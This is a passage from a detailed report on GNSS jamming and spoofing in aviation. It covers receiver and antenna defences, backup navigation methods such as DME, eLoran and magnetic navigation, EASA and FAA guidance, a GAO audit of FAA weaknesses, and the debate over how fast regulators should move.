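| SBAS authentication | Corrections and integrity warnings | Draft standards in validation; panel approval planned for June 2027 |
| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | Distance measurement on E6 | In testing |
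| GPS Chimera | Orbit data and distance measurement | Experimental |

The dates for the first two come from the European GNSS Service Centre and ICAO's *Report on the Navigation Systems Panel Activities* (2026). ICAO's Air Navigation Commission still needs to review the OSNMA standards. ICAO's *SBAS Authentication Service SARPs Baseline Draft for Validation* gives 2029 as the target date from which the SBAS standards would apply.

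The more complete authentication schemes are further from use on airliners. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that testing on satellites began in December 2025, with encryption planned for nearly the whole constellation during 2026. The service uses the E6 signal at 1,278.75 MHz, but RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the work plan for US satellite-navigation standards, considers only signals at 1,575.42 and 1,176.45 MHz, so airliners could not use the service under that plan.

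Chimera depends on NTS-3, an experimental satellite. SatNews (2025) reported in August that the satellite had launched. AFRL's *Navigation Technology Satellite* describes a one-year programme of several experiments, including Chimera. There appears to be no public date for adding Chimera to operational GPS satellites.

### Do more frequencies and constellations solve the problem?

A receiver that uses several frequencies can switch to the others if a spoofer attacks only one. NavtechGPS describes a test in which counterfeit signals appeared on L1, the main GPS frequency. One receiver switched to two other frequencies and kept an accurate position. Another detected a problem and stopped giving a position, while a receiver that used only L1 followed the counterfeit signals. The result comes from material promoting multi-frequency receivers, but the advantage is real when the other frequencies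 are unaffected.

Curran and colleagues used a low-cost single-frequency radio to produce counterfeit signals on two GPS frequencies at once. A survey-grade receiver on a desk in the Netherlands accepted the signals and showed a position in Norway for more than 30 minutes. The researchers wanted to disprove the belief that imitating several frequencies is too difficult for an attacker with cheap equipment.

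This test sent the signal through a cable, and less than 0.5% of the radio's output was useful to the spoofer. An attack over the air by the same method would need at least 200 times as much total power as the useful signal. The $400 device imitated GPS and Galileo on a single frequency, and the two-frequency test used only GPS signals. RNTF's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) combines these two experiments when it describes the work as a $400 device that spoofed all GNSS signals simultaneously.

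Extra constellations have a similar limitation. If a spoofer imitates GPS but not Galileo, the two positions will disagree, but the receiver still has to decide which one to trust. Galileo's main signal is also on the same frequency as GPS L1, so one jammer can block both. A receiver can use OSNMA to help check unauthenticated signals, but *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (Ardizzon, 2023) describes a way to defeat each of the checks it covers that mix authenticated and unauthenticated signals.

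Using more satellite signals makes a receiver harder to attack, and helps most against spoofers that fake only some of them. But it doesn't prove where any signal came from, because anyone can copy an open signal on any frequency.

### Null-steering antennas

An antenna array can both detect interference and cancel much of it before it reaches the receiver. Suppose a jammer's signal reaches the second element a quarter of a cycle after it reaches the first. If the electronics delay the first element's signal by the same amount and subtract it from the second's, the jammer's signal cancels out. A satellite signal from another direction arrives with a different phase difference, so some of it remains.

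An array of N elements can normally cancel signals from up to N − 1 directions, called nulls. In the earlier example, the signal from a 10-watt jammer reached an aircraft 300 km away at −106 dBm. A null that weakened it by 30 dB would reduce it to −136 dBm, which is 25 dB below the receiver's noise of −111 dBm.

Engineers call such arrays controlled reception pattern antennas, or CRPAs. GPS World's *First Fix* calls them "the single most effective counter" to jamming and spoofing. The simplest designs detect interference because it is much stronger than the satellite signals, which are normally below the noise. These designs might miss a spoofer that matches the satellites' power, so the array would also have to measure the direction of the spoofer's signal to remove it.

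Airliners lack these antennas partly because the United States treated them as military equipment. In August 2025 the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) removed certain types from the munitions list, along with some systems that protect GNSS against jamming and spoofing, effective 15 September. The antennas moved to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list, according to GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list*. An earlier version of the rule would still have restricted some antennas that identify a signal's direction, but the department changed it after a commenter pointed this out.

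Export controls alone can't explain this, because companies outside the United States had built and sold such antennas for years without the same restrictions, as RNTF's *First Fix* (2025) notes. Civil aviation had no standard for certifying the antennas, and airlines had little reason to pay for them until airliners began to encounter regular interference. A new antenna also has to work with the aircraft's existing receiver, structure and wiring. RNTF argues that the slow approval process for new equipment doesn't account for the risk to aircraft that fly without it in the meantime.

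### Certified equipment and likely dates

EUROCAE, a European body, develops the standard for dual-frequency receivers jointly with RTCA, and the current version dates from October 2023. That version, *Minimum Operational Performance Standard for Dual-Frequency Multi-Constellation Satellite-Based Augmentation System Airborne Equipment* (2023), states that it does not support production approval. GlobalSpec lists the standard's appendix on types of spoofing signal as informative, so it doesn't impose requirements.

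RTCA's June 2026 plan gives these publication dates for the next standards:

| Equipment | Planned publication |
|---|---|
| Dual-frequency receivers for GPS, Galileo and SBAS | June 2027 |
| Single-frequency null-steering antennas | June 2027 |
| Inertial systems aided by dual-frequency GNSS | September 2028 |
| Dual-frequency null-steering antennas | March 2030 |

The receiver standard is due to cover OSNMA, interference detection and resistance to jamming and spoofing. The plan is inconsistent about SBAS authentication, listing it both for this edition and among the items under consideration for a later one. The first antenna standard is mainly meant to counter jamming on the main GPS and Galileo frequency without major changes to existing aircraft equipment. RTCA will consider direction finding for the 2030 version. The inertial standard will define outputs to alert other equipment when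 the system has detected interference.

After each standard is published, regulators have to adopt it, manufacturers have to certify products against it, and airlines need approval to install those products on each type of aircraft. If the 2027 standards appear on time, the first airliners might carry certified receivers or antennas around the end of the decade, with most retrofits in the 2030s. These dates are estimates, because RTCA gives no installation dates and its timetable has already slipped for another satellite-navigation standard. Until then, airlines will have to rely mainly on software updates to the receivers they already have.

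## Navigating when satellite signals are unavailable

Until better receivers arrive, a crew that loses GNSS depends on radio beacons and inertial sensors.

Aviation authorities express navigation accuracy as a limit in nautical miles. On an "RNAV 1" route, an aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) of its intended path for 95% of the time. "RNP 1" has the same limit, but the aircraft must also monitor its own accuracy and alert the crew if it falls short. Osechas and McGraw (2024), in *Complementing GNSS for Resilient Performance Based Navigation*, explain that only GNSS currently qualifies for RNP. An aircraft that loses it can often continue on RNAV routes but not on RNP ones. (The RNT Foundation, which argues for backups to GNSS, supported their study.)

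### Position from beacons and inertial sensors

A DME reading places the aircraft on a circle around the station. Two stations give two circles, which cross at two points, and the flight management system picks the one nearer the aircraft's last known position. It also needs the altitude, because DME measures the slanting distance to the station. When an aircraft is 36,000 feet directly above a station, the reading is 6 nautical miles, although the horizontal distance is zero.

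The result depends heavily on where the stations are. If each distance has an error σ and the directions to the two stations differ by an angle α, the position error is about

√2 σ / sin α

With distance errors of 0.2 miles, the position error is 0.28 miles when the directions are at right angles, 0.57 miles when they are 30 degrees apart and 1.6 miles when they are 10 degrees apart.

A VOR station gives a bearing, so the position error grows with distance. A 3-degree bearing error puts the position off by 0.6 miles at 12 miles from the station and by 3.9 miles at 75 miles. Osechas and McGraw cite FAA limits under which one VOR with DME supports a 1-mile limit out to 12 miles and a 5-mile limit out to 75 miles. A pair of DME stations supports the 1-mile limit out to about 140 miles.

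Inertial sensors need no station, but at a drift of 2 nautical miles an hour, an aircraft that starts from a perfect position exceeds a 1-mile limit after 30 minutes and a 5-mile limit after two and a half hours. These times are slightly generous, because the limit also covers how closely the autopilot or pilot follows the route:

total error² = navigation error² + steering error²

If the steering error is 0.5 miles, only 0.87 miles of the 1-mile limit remains for drift, which takes 26 minutes. (Real drift also rises and falls in a cycle of about 84 minutes instead of growing in a straight line.)

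DME and inertial navigation work well together because the inertial unit covers the gaps between stations and each new DME fix removes the accumulated drift. At 450 knots, an aircraft can cross a gap of about 200 miles before the drift reaches a 1-mile limit. In the United States, aircraft that use DME for area navigation must combine it with an inertial unit, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

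### Where the fallback runs out

Beacons on land do not reach the middle of an ocean, so an aircraft without satellite signals there must rely on its inertial sensors. If its position estimate drifted by 2 miles an hour, it would be 8 miles off after four hours. Controllers can allow for that error by spacing aircraft widely, but it would be far too large near an airport.

Ground beacons are harder to receive at low altitude because their signals need a line of sight. By the radio-horizon formula, an aircraft at 5,000 feet can receive a ground-level station from 87 miles away, but an aircraft at 1,000 feet can receive it from only 39. The FAA plans for nearly continuous VOR coverage at 5,000 feet above the ground and higher, with gaps below. Mountains block more of the signals, and the agency is retaining most of the VORs already in the mountainous west.

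None of these methods can guide an aircraft down to a runway in cloud as precisely as an ILS. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, counts 1,290 basic ILS procedures in the United States, compared with 4,985 satellite-based LPV and LP procedures. Many smaller airports therefore have no equivalent approach when GPS fails. The FAA has designated "MON airports" to keep aircraft within 100 miles of an ILS, localizer or VOR approach that needs neither GPS nor radar, but only where that coverage already existed. A small aircraft flying at 120 knots takes 50 minutes to cover 100 miles, so it needs enough fuel to get there.

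An aircraft needs a suitable receiver to navigate by ground-based radio beacons such as DME and VOR. US airlines must carry a navigation system independent of GPS, but most private aircraft with a WAAS receiver need no other system while WAAS is working. Many drones have neither DME nor VOR receivers, and a drone without a remote pilot has no one to navigate by sight instead.

Even aircraft with the right equipment may need help from controllers. Over 90% of commercial flights can navigate with pairs of DME beacons, according to *GNSS RFI Mitigation* (Berz, 2026), a presentation from Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Yet crews needed headings from controllers in about a fifth of the cases reported in 2024 in one control region beside a conflict zone, according to CANSO. Beacon coverage may be poor there, and spoofing can make the flight management system choose the wrong beacons.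 In very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that inspect the beacons, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

### How many beacons to keep

In 2016 the FAA adopted a plan to close about a third of its VORs and keep the rest as a minimum operational network for aircraft without DME navigation. It extended many VORs' approved range at 5,000 feet from 40 to 70 miles so that fewer stations could cover the same area.

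By April 2026 the FAA had closed 215 of the 303 VORs it had listed for closure. It was ending the programme that year because of funding constraints and other priorities. The programme's last closures were due by 9 July. Lawrence wrote that the FAA would keep additional VORs as a result, although it could still close others through its normal process. Some gaps remain, and Niles (2026), who works on the VOR programme, proposed making them clearer to pilots and controllers.

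Beacons on the list can still fail. Most American DME and VOR stations are more than 30 years old, and the FAA has no contract to buy replacement VORs. Its options include taking parts from some stations to repair others.

The FAA is investing more in DME, which airliners use. It plans to add about 123 stations, completing en-route coverage in the 2027 financial year and coverage around the 62 busiest airports by 2035. All of Q13, a 591-mile route from Oregon to Las Vegas, used to require GNSS, but new DME coverage has already removed that requirement above 25,000 feet.

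DME can support most European RNAV 1 routes, which require accuracy within 1 mile, whereas the American network broadly supports only a 5-mile limit and meets the 1-mile limit in selected areas. Berz describes en-route coverage in Europe as highly redundant. However, some European regions have no free DME channels for new stations, and EASA and EUROCONTROL acknowledge that conventional beacons are scarce in some areas.

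EUROCONTROL is managing work on a Europe-wide minimum network of VOR and DME stations by 2030, according to the RNT Foundation's *Europe establishing VOR & DME MON to combat GNSS interference* (2025). ICAO has no definition of "minimum" in this context, and CANSO found that some countries take it to mean just enough equipment to reach an airport and land, while others take it to mean enough to keep normal traffic moving. EUROCONTROL's *Minimum Operating Network Concept and Design Criteria* also includes closing some equipment to save money.

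### Better ground signals

The nearest-term improvement is to use three or more DME stations at once. The extra distance measurement lets the aircraft check its own position, which could qualify DME for RNP 1. Enhanced DME would add a more precise signal and could meet a 0.3-nautical-mile (556-metre) limit. Upgraded stations would still serve older aircraft. In September 2026 Berz expected enhanced DME to reach technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype that works in realistic conditions. New standards for the DME equipment on aircraft are due in late 2027.

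eLoran is a modernised form of Loran-C, the long-range system whose future the United States was considering in 2002. Synchronised transmitters send pulses at 100 kHz, and the receiver calculates its position from their arrival times. At that frequency the signals follow the curve of the Earth, so they can reach low-flying aircraft up to about 1,000 miles away. The wavelength is 3 km, which makes an efficient transmitter very large and therefore makes jamming or spoofing over a wide area difficult.

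Osechas and McGraw expect eLoran to support a 1-mile limit over long distances and a 0.3-mile limit within about 50 miles of a station that measures local errors. These are predictions for a well-equipped network rather than results from recent flights. When they wrote in December 2024, eLoran had no certified airborne receiver and no industry standard for designing one.

A third approach is to measure distances with a data link that aircraft will need for messages anyway. The main candidate is LDACS, a digital successor to today's aviation radio links. Early flight tests with LDACS signals met the 1-mile limit, and simulations suggest they could meet a 0.3-mile limit. A project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set a target of errors below 40 metres 95% of the time, according to DLR's *PEAC*.

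DLR's *Complementary PNT* (2026) describes a two-way version of LDACS navigation, in which messages travel in both directions to transfer time and measure distance. It would need fewer ground stations and less exact synchronisation between them. LDACS authenticates its data, so an attacker could not simply forge a station's messages, but relaying a genuine signal late might still make a station seem further away. DLR's *MIAR* project plans flight trials to bring improved LDACS technology to readiness level 6. As of late 2024, ICAO was standardising LDACS for communications, but work on a navigation standard had not begun.

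A 2025 trial used a maritime data link instead. *VDES R-Mode Flight Experiments* (2025) reports errors below 204 metres 95% of the time, despite interference from other signals. The aircraft flew only 400 metres above the port of Hamburg, where the transmitters were, so the result provides little evidence about coverage at cruising altitude.

### Satellites in low orbit

GPS satellites orbit about 25 times higher than a satellite at 800 km. With the same transmitter, the lower satellite would deliver a signal more than 600 times stronger to a receiver directly below. Jamming that signal would require correspondingly more power, but it would still be possible. A low satellite also covers a smaller area, so worldwide service needs many more satellites.

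Iridium already sells a positioning service that uses satellites in low Earth orbit. The receiver calculates its position from Doppler shifts measured over several minutes, which suits a ship better than an airliner covering 14 km a minute. An aircraft would need a stable inertial system to track its motion during the measurements. Xona and TrustPoint have proposed constellations that would give an immediate position, as GPS does.

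Researchers have also worked out positions from Starlink's internet signals. Osechas and McGraw considered this unsuitable for airliners because the operator does not guarantee the signals for navigation. They expected that certifying any low-orbit satellite system would take many years, and the European action plan lists such systems as a possibility for 2030 to 2040.

### Matching the Earth's magnetic field

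Rocks in the Earth's crust differ in magnetism, so the magnetic field varies slightly from place to place. A magnetometer on the aircraft records these variations, and software compares them with a map to correct the inertial position. The variations are faint compared with the Earth's main field, which makes up more than 99% of the signal, and the software must also remove the aircraft's own magnetism.

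*Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, 2025) reports the most precise recent result. Q-CTRL, the company that developed the system, ran the trials itself. At the end of the best flight, the system's position estimate was off by 22 metres, or 0.006% of the distance flown, which implies a flight of about 370 km. In all the airborne trials, the error was at least 11 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system with a velocity sensor.

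Those flights went no higher than about 19,000 feet, and the magnetic pattern fades with height. A pattern that repeats every λ kilometres weakens in proportion to

e^(−2πh/λ)

where h is the height above the rocks. For a pattern that repeats every 20 km, the signal at 36,000 feet is only about a fifth as strong as at 19,000 feet. Broader patterns survive better, but they fix the position less precisely.

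A larger trial by SandboxAQ and Acubed, an Airbus subsidiary, gives a better idea of typical performance. The companies collected more than 150 hours of data on flights between 200 airports across the United States, using a light aircraft and a public magnetic map. They did not choose routes with favourable geology. According to SandboxAQ's figures, reported in GPS World's *SandboxAQ and Acubed advance magnetic navigation*, the error stayed within 0.3 miles for 64% of the flight time, within 1 mile for 95% and within 2 miles throughout. The best result was under 74 metres.

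The companies reprocessed the data after the flights, so a pilot could not have used these positions at the time. Acubed's *Magnetic Navigation at Scale* describes the system as meeting RNP standards for en-route travel. The accuracy figures support that, but certification would also require evidence that the system reliably detects its own errors.

In August 2026, Honeywell and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested magnetic navigation on an Embraer 170 regional jet between Seattle and southern Alaska. The system sent positions to the pilots' tablets in real time, according to DefenseScoop. According to a Pentagon statement quoted in Task & Purpose's *Air Force tunes up quantum navigation for a fight without GPS*, the system had improved accuracy by 89% compared with "traditional backup navigation methods" after 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean.

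The error left after an 89% improvement depends on how far the backup inertial system had drifted. At 2 miles an hour, the backup would have been 8.8 miles off, leaving an error of about 1 mile. A better inertial system would leave a smaller error. The Air Force planned a test on a C-17 transport later in 2026 and had already flown an earlier magnetic system in real time on a C-17, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MagNav project successfully demonstrates real-time magnetic navigation*.

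Deceiving a magnetic navigation system from a distance would be very difficult, because the field of a magnet or coil falls with the cube of the distance. The system's weak point is its magnetic map, because many of the existing surveys, which geologists made for other purposes, vary in spacing and quality.

### Quantum inertial sensors, terrain and cameras

A quantum inertial sensor uses laser light to measure how a cloud of atoms moves relative to the aircraft. Atoms of the same kind are identical and do not wear, which should reduce the slow changes that make ordinary sensors drift. To keep its position error within 1 mile over a ten-hour flight, a system would have to drift no more than 0.1 miles an hour, one-twentieth of the 2-mile-an-hour rate.

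Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes what the company calls the first known in-flight use of such sensors for navigation, on a Beechcraft 1900D. The sensor measured acceleration and rotation in three dimensions and produced navigation data in real time. Boeing believes the technology could let airliners fly whole routes without GPS. The test is an important step towards that, but it does not establish the sensor's drift rate over ten hours.

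Armed forces have long used terrain matching to guide cruise missiles. The aircraft subtracts its radio altimeter reading from its altitude above sea level to get the height of the ground, then compares a series of these heights with a stored map to find its position. The method fails over the sea and works poorly over flat land. Airliners' radio altimeters generally read only up to about 2,500 feet, so an airliner would need a different radar to use terrain matching while cruising.

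A camera can instead match roads, rivers and coastlines to satellite images. It needs a clear view and recognisable features, and darkness, snow or seasonal changes can make matching harder. Neither camera matching nor terrain matching needs a radio signal from outside the aircraft, but false altimeter echoes could mislead terrain matching, and patterns designed to deceive machine-learning software could mislead a camera system that uses it.

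### Comparing the options

The accuracy figures in this table mix approved limits, predictions and trial results, so they do not give a strict ranking. Distances are in nautical miles unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Ground equipment | Exposure to jamming or deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOR with DME | 1-mile limit within 12 miles; 5-mile limit within 75 | Line of sight | Existing stations | Strong signals, but no real authentication |
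| Two DME stations | 1-mile limit within about 140 miles | Line of sight | Existing stations | Strong signals, but no real authentication |
| Inertial sensors | Drift of 2 miles an hour in the example | Worldwide | None | None in flight if independent of GNSS |
| Enhanced DME | 0.3-mile limit predicted | Line of sight to several stations | Upgraded stations | Strong signals; basic authentication expected |
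| eLoran | 0.3-mile limit predicted near a correction station; 1 mile elsewhere | Up to about 1,000 miles | New transmitters in most regions | Difficult to jam or imitate |
| LDACS | 1-mile limit met in flight; 0.3 miles in simulation | Line of sight | New stations | Can be jammed; data authenticated |
| Low-orbit satellites | Not established for airliners | Potentially worldwide | Control stations | Stronger than GPS, but can be jammed |
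| Magnetic matching | 22 m at best; within 1 mile for 95% of the time in the US-wide trial | Wherever maps are good enough | None, but needs surveys | Very difficult from a distance |
| Quantum inertial sensors | Not established over long flights | Worldwide | None | None in flight if independent of GNSS |
| Terrain or camera matching | Depends on the landscape and map | Poor over sea; cameras need a clear view | None, but needs maps | False echoes or misleading images |

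### Getting the backup position to other equipment

A good backup position keeps the aircraft on its route, but most current equipment would not send it to ADS-B, so controllers would still need another way to track the aircraft. Berz describes a future flight management system that would cross-check GNSS, inertial and DME data and supply one trusted position and time to every other system, including ADS-B.

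Time is harder to replace than position because inertial sensors, magnetic maps and today's DME do not provide time. An aircraft navigating by magnetic map might therefore still need a radio signal or a stable onboard clock to keep its data links working. eLoran could supply time to within 100 nanoseconds, and LDACS could also transfer it.

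## What regulators, airlines and states have done

New navigation equipment takes years to reach airliners. In the meantime, authorities have responded to interference mostly with advice on how to fly through it, and very little of that advice is binding.

### Europe's safety bulletin

Europe's main guidance began with EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage Leading to Navigation / Surveillance Degradation*, a bulletin for national authorities, air traffic control providers and airlines. EASA published it on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EASA asked authorities to keep conventional equipment working, especially ILS, and asked airlines to assess which systems on their aircraft need GNSS. It also advised airlines not to rely on a destination or alternate airport whose only approaches use satellites. The bulletin listed false "pull up" warnings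 as a possible effect 18 months before the wave of spoofing north of Baghdad.

A first revision followed in February 2023 (EASA, 2023). The second, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2023), came in November, two months after that wave began. It gave separate advice for spoofing and jamming, and now also asked manufacturers to give airlines instructions for dealing with spoofing. Crews near spoofed areas had to be ready to steer by heading, exclude GNSS from the position calculation, and stop the inertial system from updating itself with satellite data.

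By July 2024 some crews had obeyed false terrain warnings by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024) pointed out a further danger, which is that a "pull up" warning takes priority over traffic alerts. A crew climbing away from imaginary terrain might therefore get no alert about a real aircraft above. EASA asked airlines to check, before flying into a known affected area, that the backups to GNSS were working and did not themselves depend on it. (It allowed one flight with a broken backup if the aircraft needed to reach a repair station.)

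In 2023 EASA asked air traffic control providers to maintain essential ground beacons and landing aids. In the 2024 revision, it asked them only to "consider" keeping such equipment. EASA gave no reason for the change, but the softer wording leaves more room for plans to close beacons and save money.

The July 2026 revision of EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) added standard radio phrases. A crew responding to a terrain warning caused by interference can say "GNSS pull up" and the altitude it is passing, so the controller can warn every aircraft nearby. If the aircraft's clock looks wrong, the crew can request a time check. The phrases should save time on a busy frequency, but they don't help the crew decide whether a terrain warning is real.

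EASA also backed tablet apps that show pilots a recent map of interference along their route. An airline needs approval from its aviation authority to use one, under rules similar to those for weather apps. Airlines should carry fuel for longer approaches and holding, and controllers should regularly review how much traffic they can handle.

EASA also changed its advice on reporting. In 2024 it wanted crews to report any irregularity they noticed. Its detailed advice in 2026 is to report interference that is unexpected, could affect safety, or leaves the crew needing help. This makes sense where every flight meets interference, but pilots' reports could fall after July 2026 even if interference doesn't. Elsewhere in the bulletin, EASA still stresses prompt reports of "any" disruption, so airlines may differ in how they apply the advice.

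EASA stated in March 2022, November 2023, July 2024 and July 2026 that jamming and spoofing were not an "unsafe condition" that would justify a mandatory directive. It called its latest statement interim and left open the possibility of directives later. No certified receiver can yet solve the problem, so an order issued now could do little except restrict flights. The FAA did use binding orders to protect radio altimeters from 5G, but in that case manufacturers could already supply filters.

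### American alerts and joint European plans

On 25 January 2024, the FAA issued airlines an alert with no legal force, *Recognizing and Mitigating Global Positioning System (GPS) / Global Navigation Satellite System*. It recommended that airlines check official notices, plan for extra fuel, and find conventional approaches at the destination and every alternate. It asked crews to report interference to controllers immediately and follow up in writing after the flight. It also warned of less obvious effects, such as a false indication of insufficient fuel.

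In early 2026 the FAA published a longer guide for pilots. It had heavily revised the guide by March after comments from a joint government and industry team, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2026). Beauchamp told operators of Bombardier jets in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* that the first version was neither formal policy nor regulation.

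In Europe, EASA and IATA held a workshop in May 2025 and published a joint plan in June. AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* lists the plan's four areas as better information, stronger prevention, more effective use of infrastructure and airspace, and closer coordination. According to African Pilot's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risks of GNSS interference*, the plan called for better procedures for returning to conventional navigation and for civil and military bodies to share interference data. The plan set an agenda for later work and was not legally binding.

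On 6 June 2025, 13 EU countries wrote to the European Commission to ask for immediate action. EASA and EUROCONTROL released an action plan in response more than nine months later, on 26 March 2026, according to EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026). The plan relies on cooperation with manufacturers "over the longer term" to make onboard equipment more resistant (EASA, 2026). The quicker results are the July bulletin, which drew on a joint task force's work, and a list of affected regions that EASA updates weekly (EASA, 2026).

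In February 2026 IATA set out what it wanted from each party. It asked airlines to track interference in their flight data and consider simulator training. It also proposed two measures for air traffic control:

- Ground equipment should compare each aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude and alert the controller if the aircraft is too low.
- Traffic systems should alert controllers when the quality values in an aircraft's ADS-B reports drop sharply.

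Spoofing doesn't affect pressure altitude, so the altitude check is a useful backup when spoofing has made an aircraft's terrain warning system unreliable. The ground equipment also needs the aircraft's horizontal position to know which terrain is below, and it should take that position from radar rather than ADS-B. The quality check should work well for jamming but less well for spoofing, which often leaves the quality values high.

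All this advice helps aircraft cope with interference but does not reduce it. According to IATA, GPS losses rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024, and a provisional 57 in 2025.

### Why international law has not stopped it

The founding treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, forbids radio stations in one country from causing harmful interference to another country's services. But it leaves governments free to run military radio installations, which have to follow the interference rules only as far as possible. A state that jams GPS to stop drones can argue that it had no practical alternative.

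The ITU also runs an online system for governments to report interference with satellite services, and its 2023 world radio conference agreed a resolution on GNSS interference. IATA advises airlines to rule out faulty equipment first and then report to the radio authority responsible for the affected airspace. That authority can trace a driver with a jammer, as American officials did near Newark, but it can't switch off a foreign army's transmitter across the border and may have little influence over its own country's forces.

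ICAO can set standards, make requests and condemn a state's actions, but it can't force the state to stop. According to IATA, military forces are the largest source of deliberate, seriously disruptive interference, and some states carried on despite ICAO's requests. The aviation blog post *Building Resilience to GNSS Jamming & Spoofing* (2025) reports that ICAO's Assembly of member states passed a resolution that year condemning interference with satellite navigation because of its effect on safety.

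A resolution like this can add to diplomatic pressure, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour, and ship data still showed signs of spoofing the following winter. Estonia and Finland have blamed Russia for jamming in their region, which Russia has denied, according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026).

### Coordinating with military exercises

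Governments have more control over jamming in their own exercises, because someone knows in advance where and when it will happen and can stop it if an aircraft gets into trouble. EUROCONTROL has published guidelines for coordinating such tests, and since 2024 EASA has asked national authorities to encourage coordination before armed forces test or use jamming equipment. IATA wants states to exercise caution "to the maximum extent possible" during exercises and operations. The FAA has promised more detailed notices to pilots about GPS disruptions, according to its minutes, *GPS Interference*.

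Crews need updates on jamming during a flight as well as a notice beforehand. The crew of the fatal air ambulance flight in New Mexico had a notice, but there is no record of anyone telling them when the jamming stopped or resumed. Controllers could easily pass on both times by radio. Such coordination will help much less near war zones, where most of the interference occurs and where forces have good reason to keep their jamming secret.

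### The American audit

Congress ordered an audit of how well American airspace can withstand attacks on its radio signals, and GAO published the results on 21 September 2026. According to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026), the auditors examined eight systems that depend on radio and found that the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of them. The FAA therefore lacks a sound basis for deciding which weaknesses to fix first, though the missing assessments don't show that the seven systems are unsafe.

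The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time, so it usually starts investigating only after someone reports a problem. Suitable monitoring tools exist, but officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason the FAA didn't have them. By GAO's count, the unexplained interference around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures.

GAO judged the FAA's cooperation with other organisations against eight recommended practices and found that the FAA fully met two and partly met six. The FAA had assigned roles within government groups but had no procedures for sharing information with partners outside those groups. Airlines and manufacturers hold much of the data on interference, so the lack of procedures could slow an investigation even if the FAA had better sensors.

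### Forged text messages to cockpits

The audit also covered two systems that carry text messages to aircraft: CPDLC, which controllers use, and ACARS, an older system that airlines also use to exchange messages with their flights. Both have weak authentication and encryption, so an attacker could forge a message that appears to come from a controller or the airline by imitating the format and address of a real one.

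GAO's main example is a forged message cancelling a flight's clearance, which could delay the aircraft and disrupt other traffic. Another is a message that could make a flight unsafe. Both examples are hypothetical. Crews can confirm a suspicious instruction by voice, and a controller may notice a reply to a message that no controller sent. A forged message that looks routine is more dangerous because the crew has no reason to check it.

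Authentication would fix this by proving who sent a message. Encryption alone would not, because it hides the contents without necessarily proving who sent them. Text messages should have more room for authentication data than ADS-B reports do, but authenticating them raises the same problem of managing keys across national borders.

The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations on the FAA's behalf, including continuous monitoring of interference and stronger authentication for both text systems. Claims Journal reported that Senator Ron Wyden called the communications "incredibly insecure" and criticised the FAA for not requiring the industry to use secure ones. Accepting a recommendation to plan for better security is a weaker commitment than setting a deadline for aircraft to have it.

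### The search for a detection system

The FAA had begun looking for a monitoring system before GAO published its audit. It arranged to meet potential suppliers from 13 to 15 October 2026, with some sessions classified, according to *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA wants a wide network of sensors that send data to a central system, which would detect and locate interference around airports, along air routes and over the oceans. It may buy this as a service instead of owning the equipment, which would spread the cost over time. The agency has not announced a deployment date or said who would receive the alerts.

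Full coverage from the ground would be expensive because of the radio horizon. A sensor on a 30-metre mast can pick up a transmitter at ground level from about 12 nautical miles (23 km) away, so it covers about 1,600 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take nearly 5,000 sensors with no overlap, and locating a transmitter from arrival times requires overlap because several sensors must receive the same signal. The FAA could instead concentrate ground sensors around busy airports and elsewhere use data from aircraft, which can pick up signals from much further away.

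Who gets the alerts matters as much as the sensors. Alerts would help investigators find a jammer before it moves. Controllers would need reliable alerts within seconds or minutes to warn crews. A false alarm could make them restrict traffic for no reason.

### The dispute over pace

Critics accept that new equipment needs testing but argue that regulators ignore the danger of waiting for it. Aviation Week's podcast *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* calls the journalist Graham Warwick's assessment of American regulators "scathing". In a summary by RNTF, Warwick says that changes to airliners take years to approve and install because nobody wants them to go wrong and hurt people. He argues that the industry doesn't weigh that risk against the danger of leaving a threat unanswered in the meantime.

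At the summer 2024 rate, about 2.4 million flights would be spoofed during a five-year delay. Most would land safely, as they do now, so the figure shows how often crews would have to manage without trustworthy GPS, not how many accidents a faster process would prevent.

The case for caution is also strong, because a defence can fail. Suppose a new receiver wrongly rejects genuine GPS signals on one flight in 1,000. If it were fitted to all of the more than 44,000 flights the FAA handles each day, about 44 would lose GPS daily as a result. That could be worse than the original problem over most of the United States, where spoofing is rare, though the same receiver would probably be a great improvement in the eastern Mediterranean, where crews encounter spoofing regularly. Changes to terrain warnings need particular care, since a filter that removes false alerts might also remove a real one.

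This suggests that regulators should move faster on some measures than on others. Boeing's three phases, which Thomas and colleagues describe, already put the quickest measures first. Regulators could also let airlines try new equipment first on the routes with the most interference, where it would help most, while keeping the old equipment as a backup. Regulators would then learn how often the new equipment fails before requiring it everywhere.

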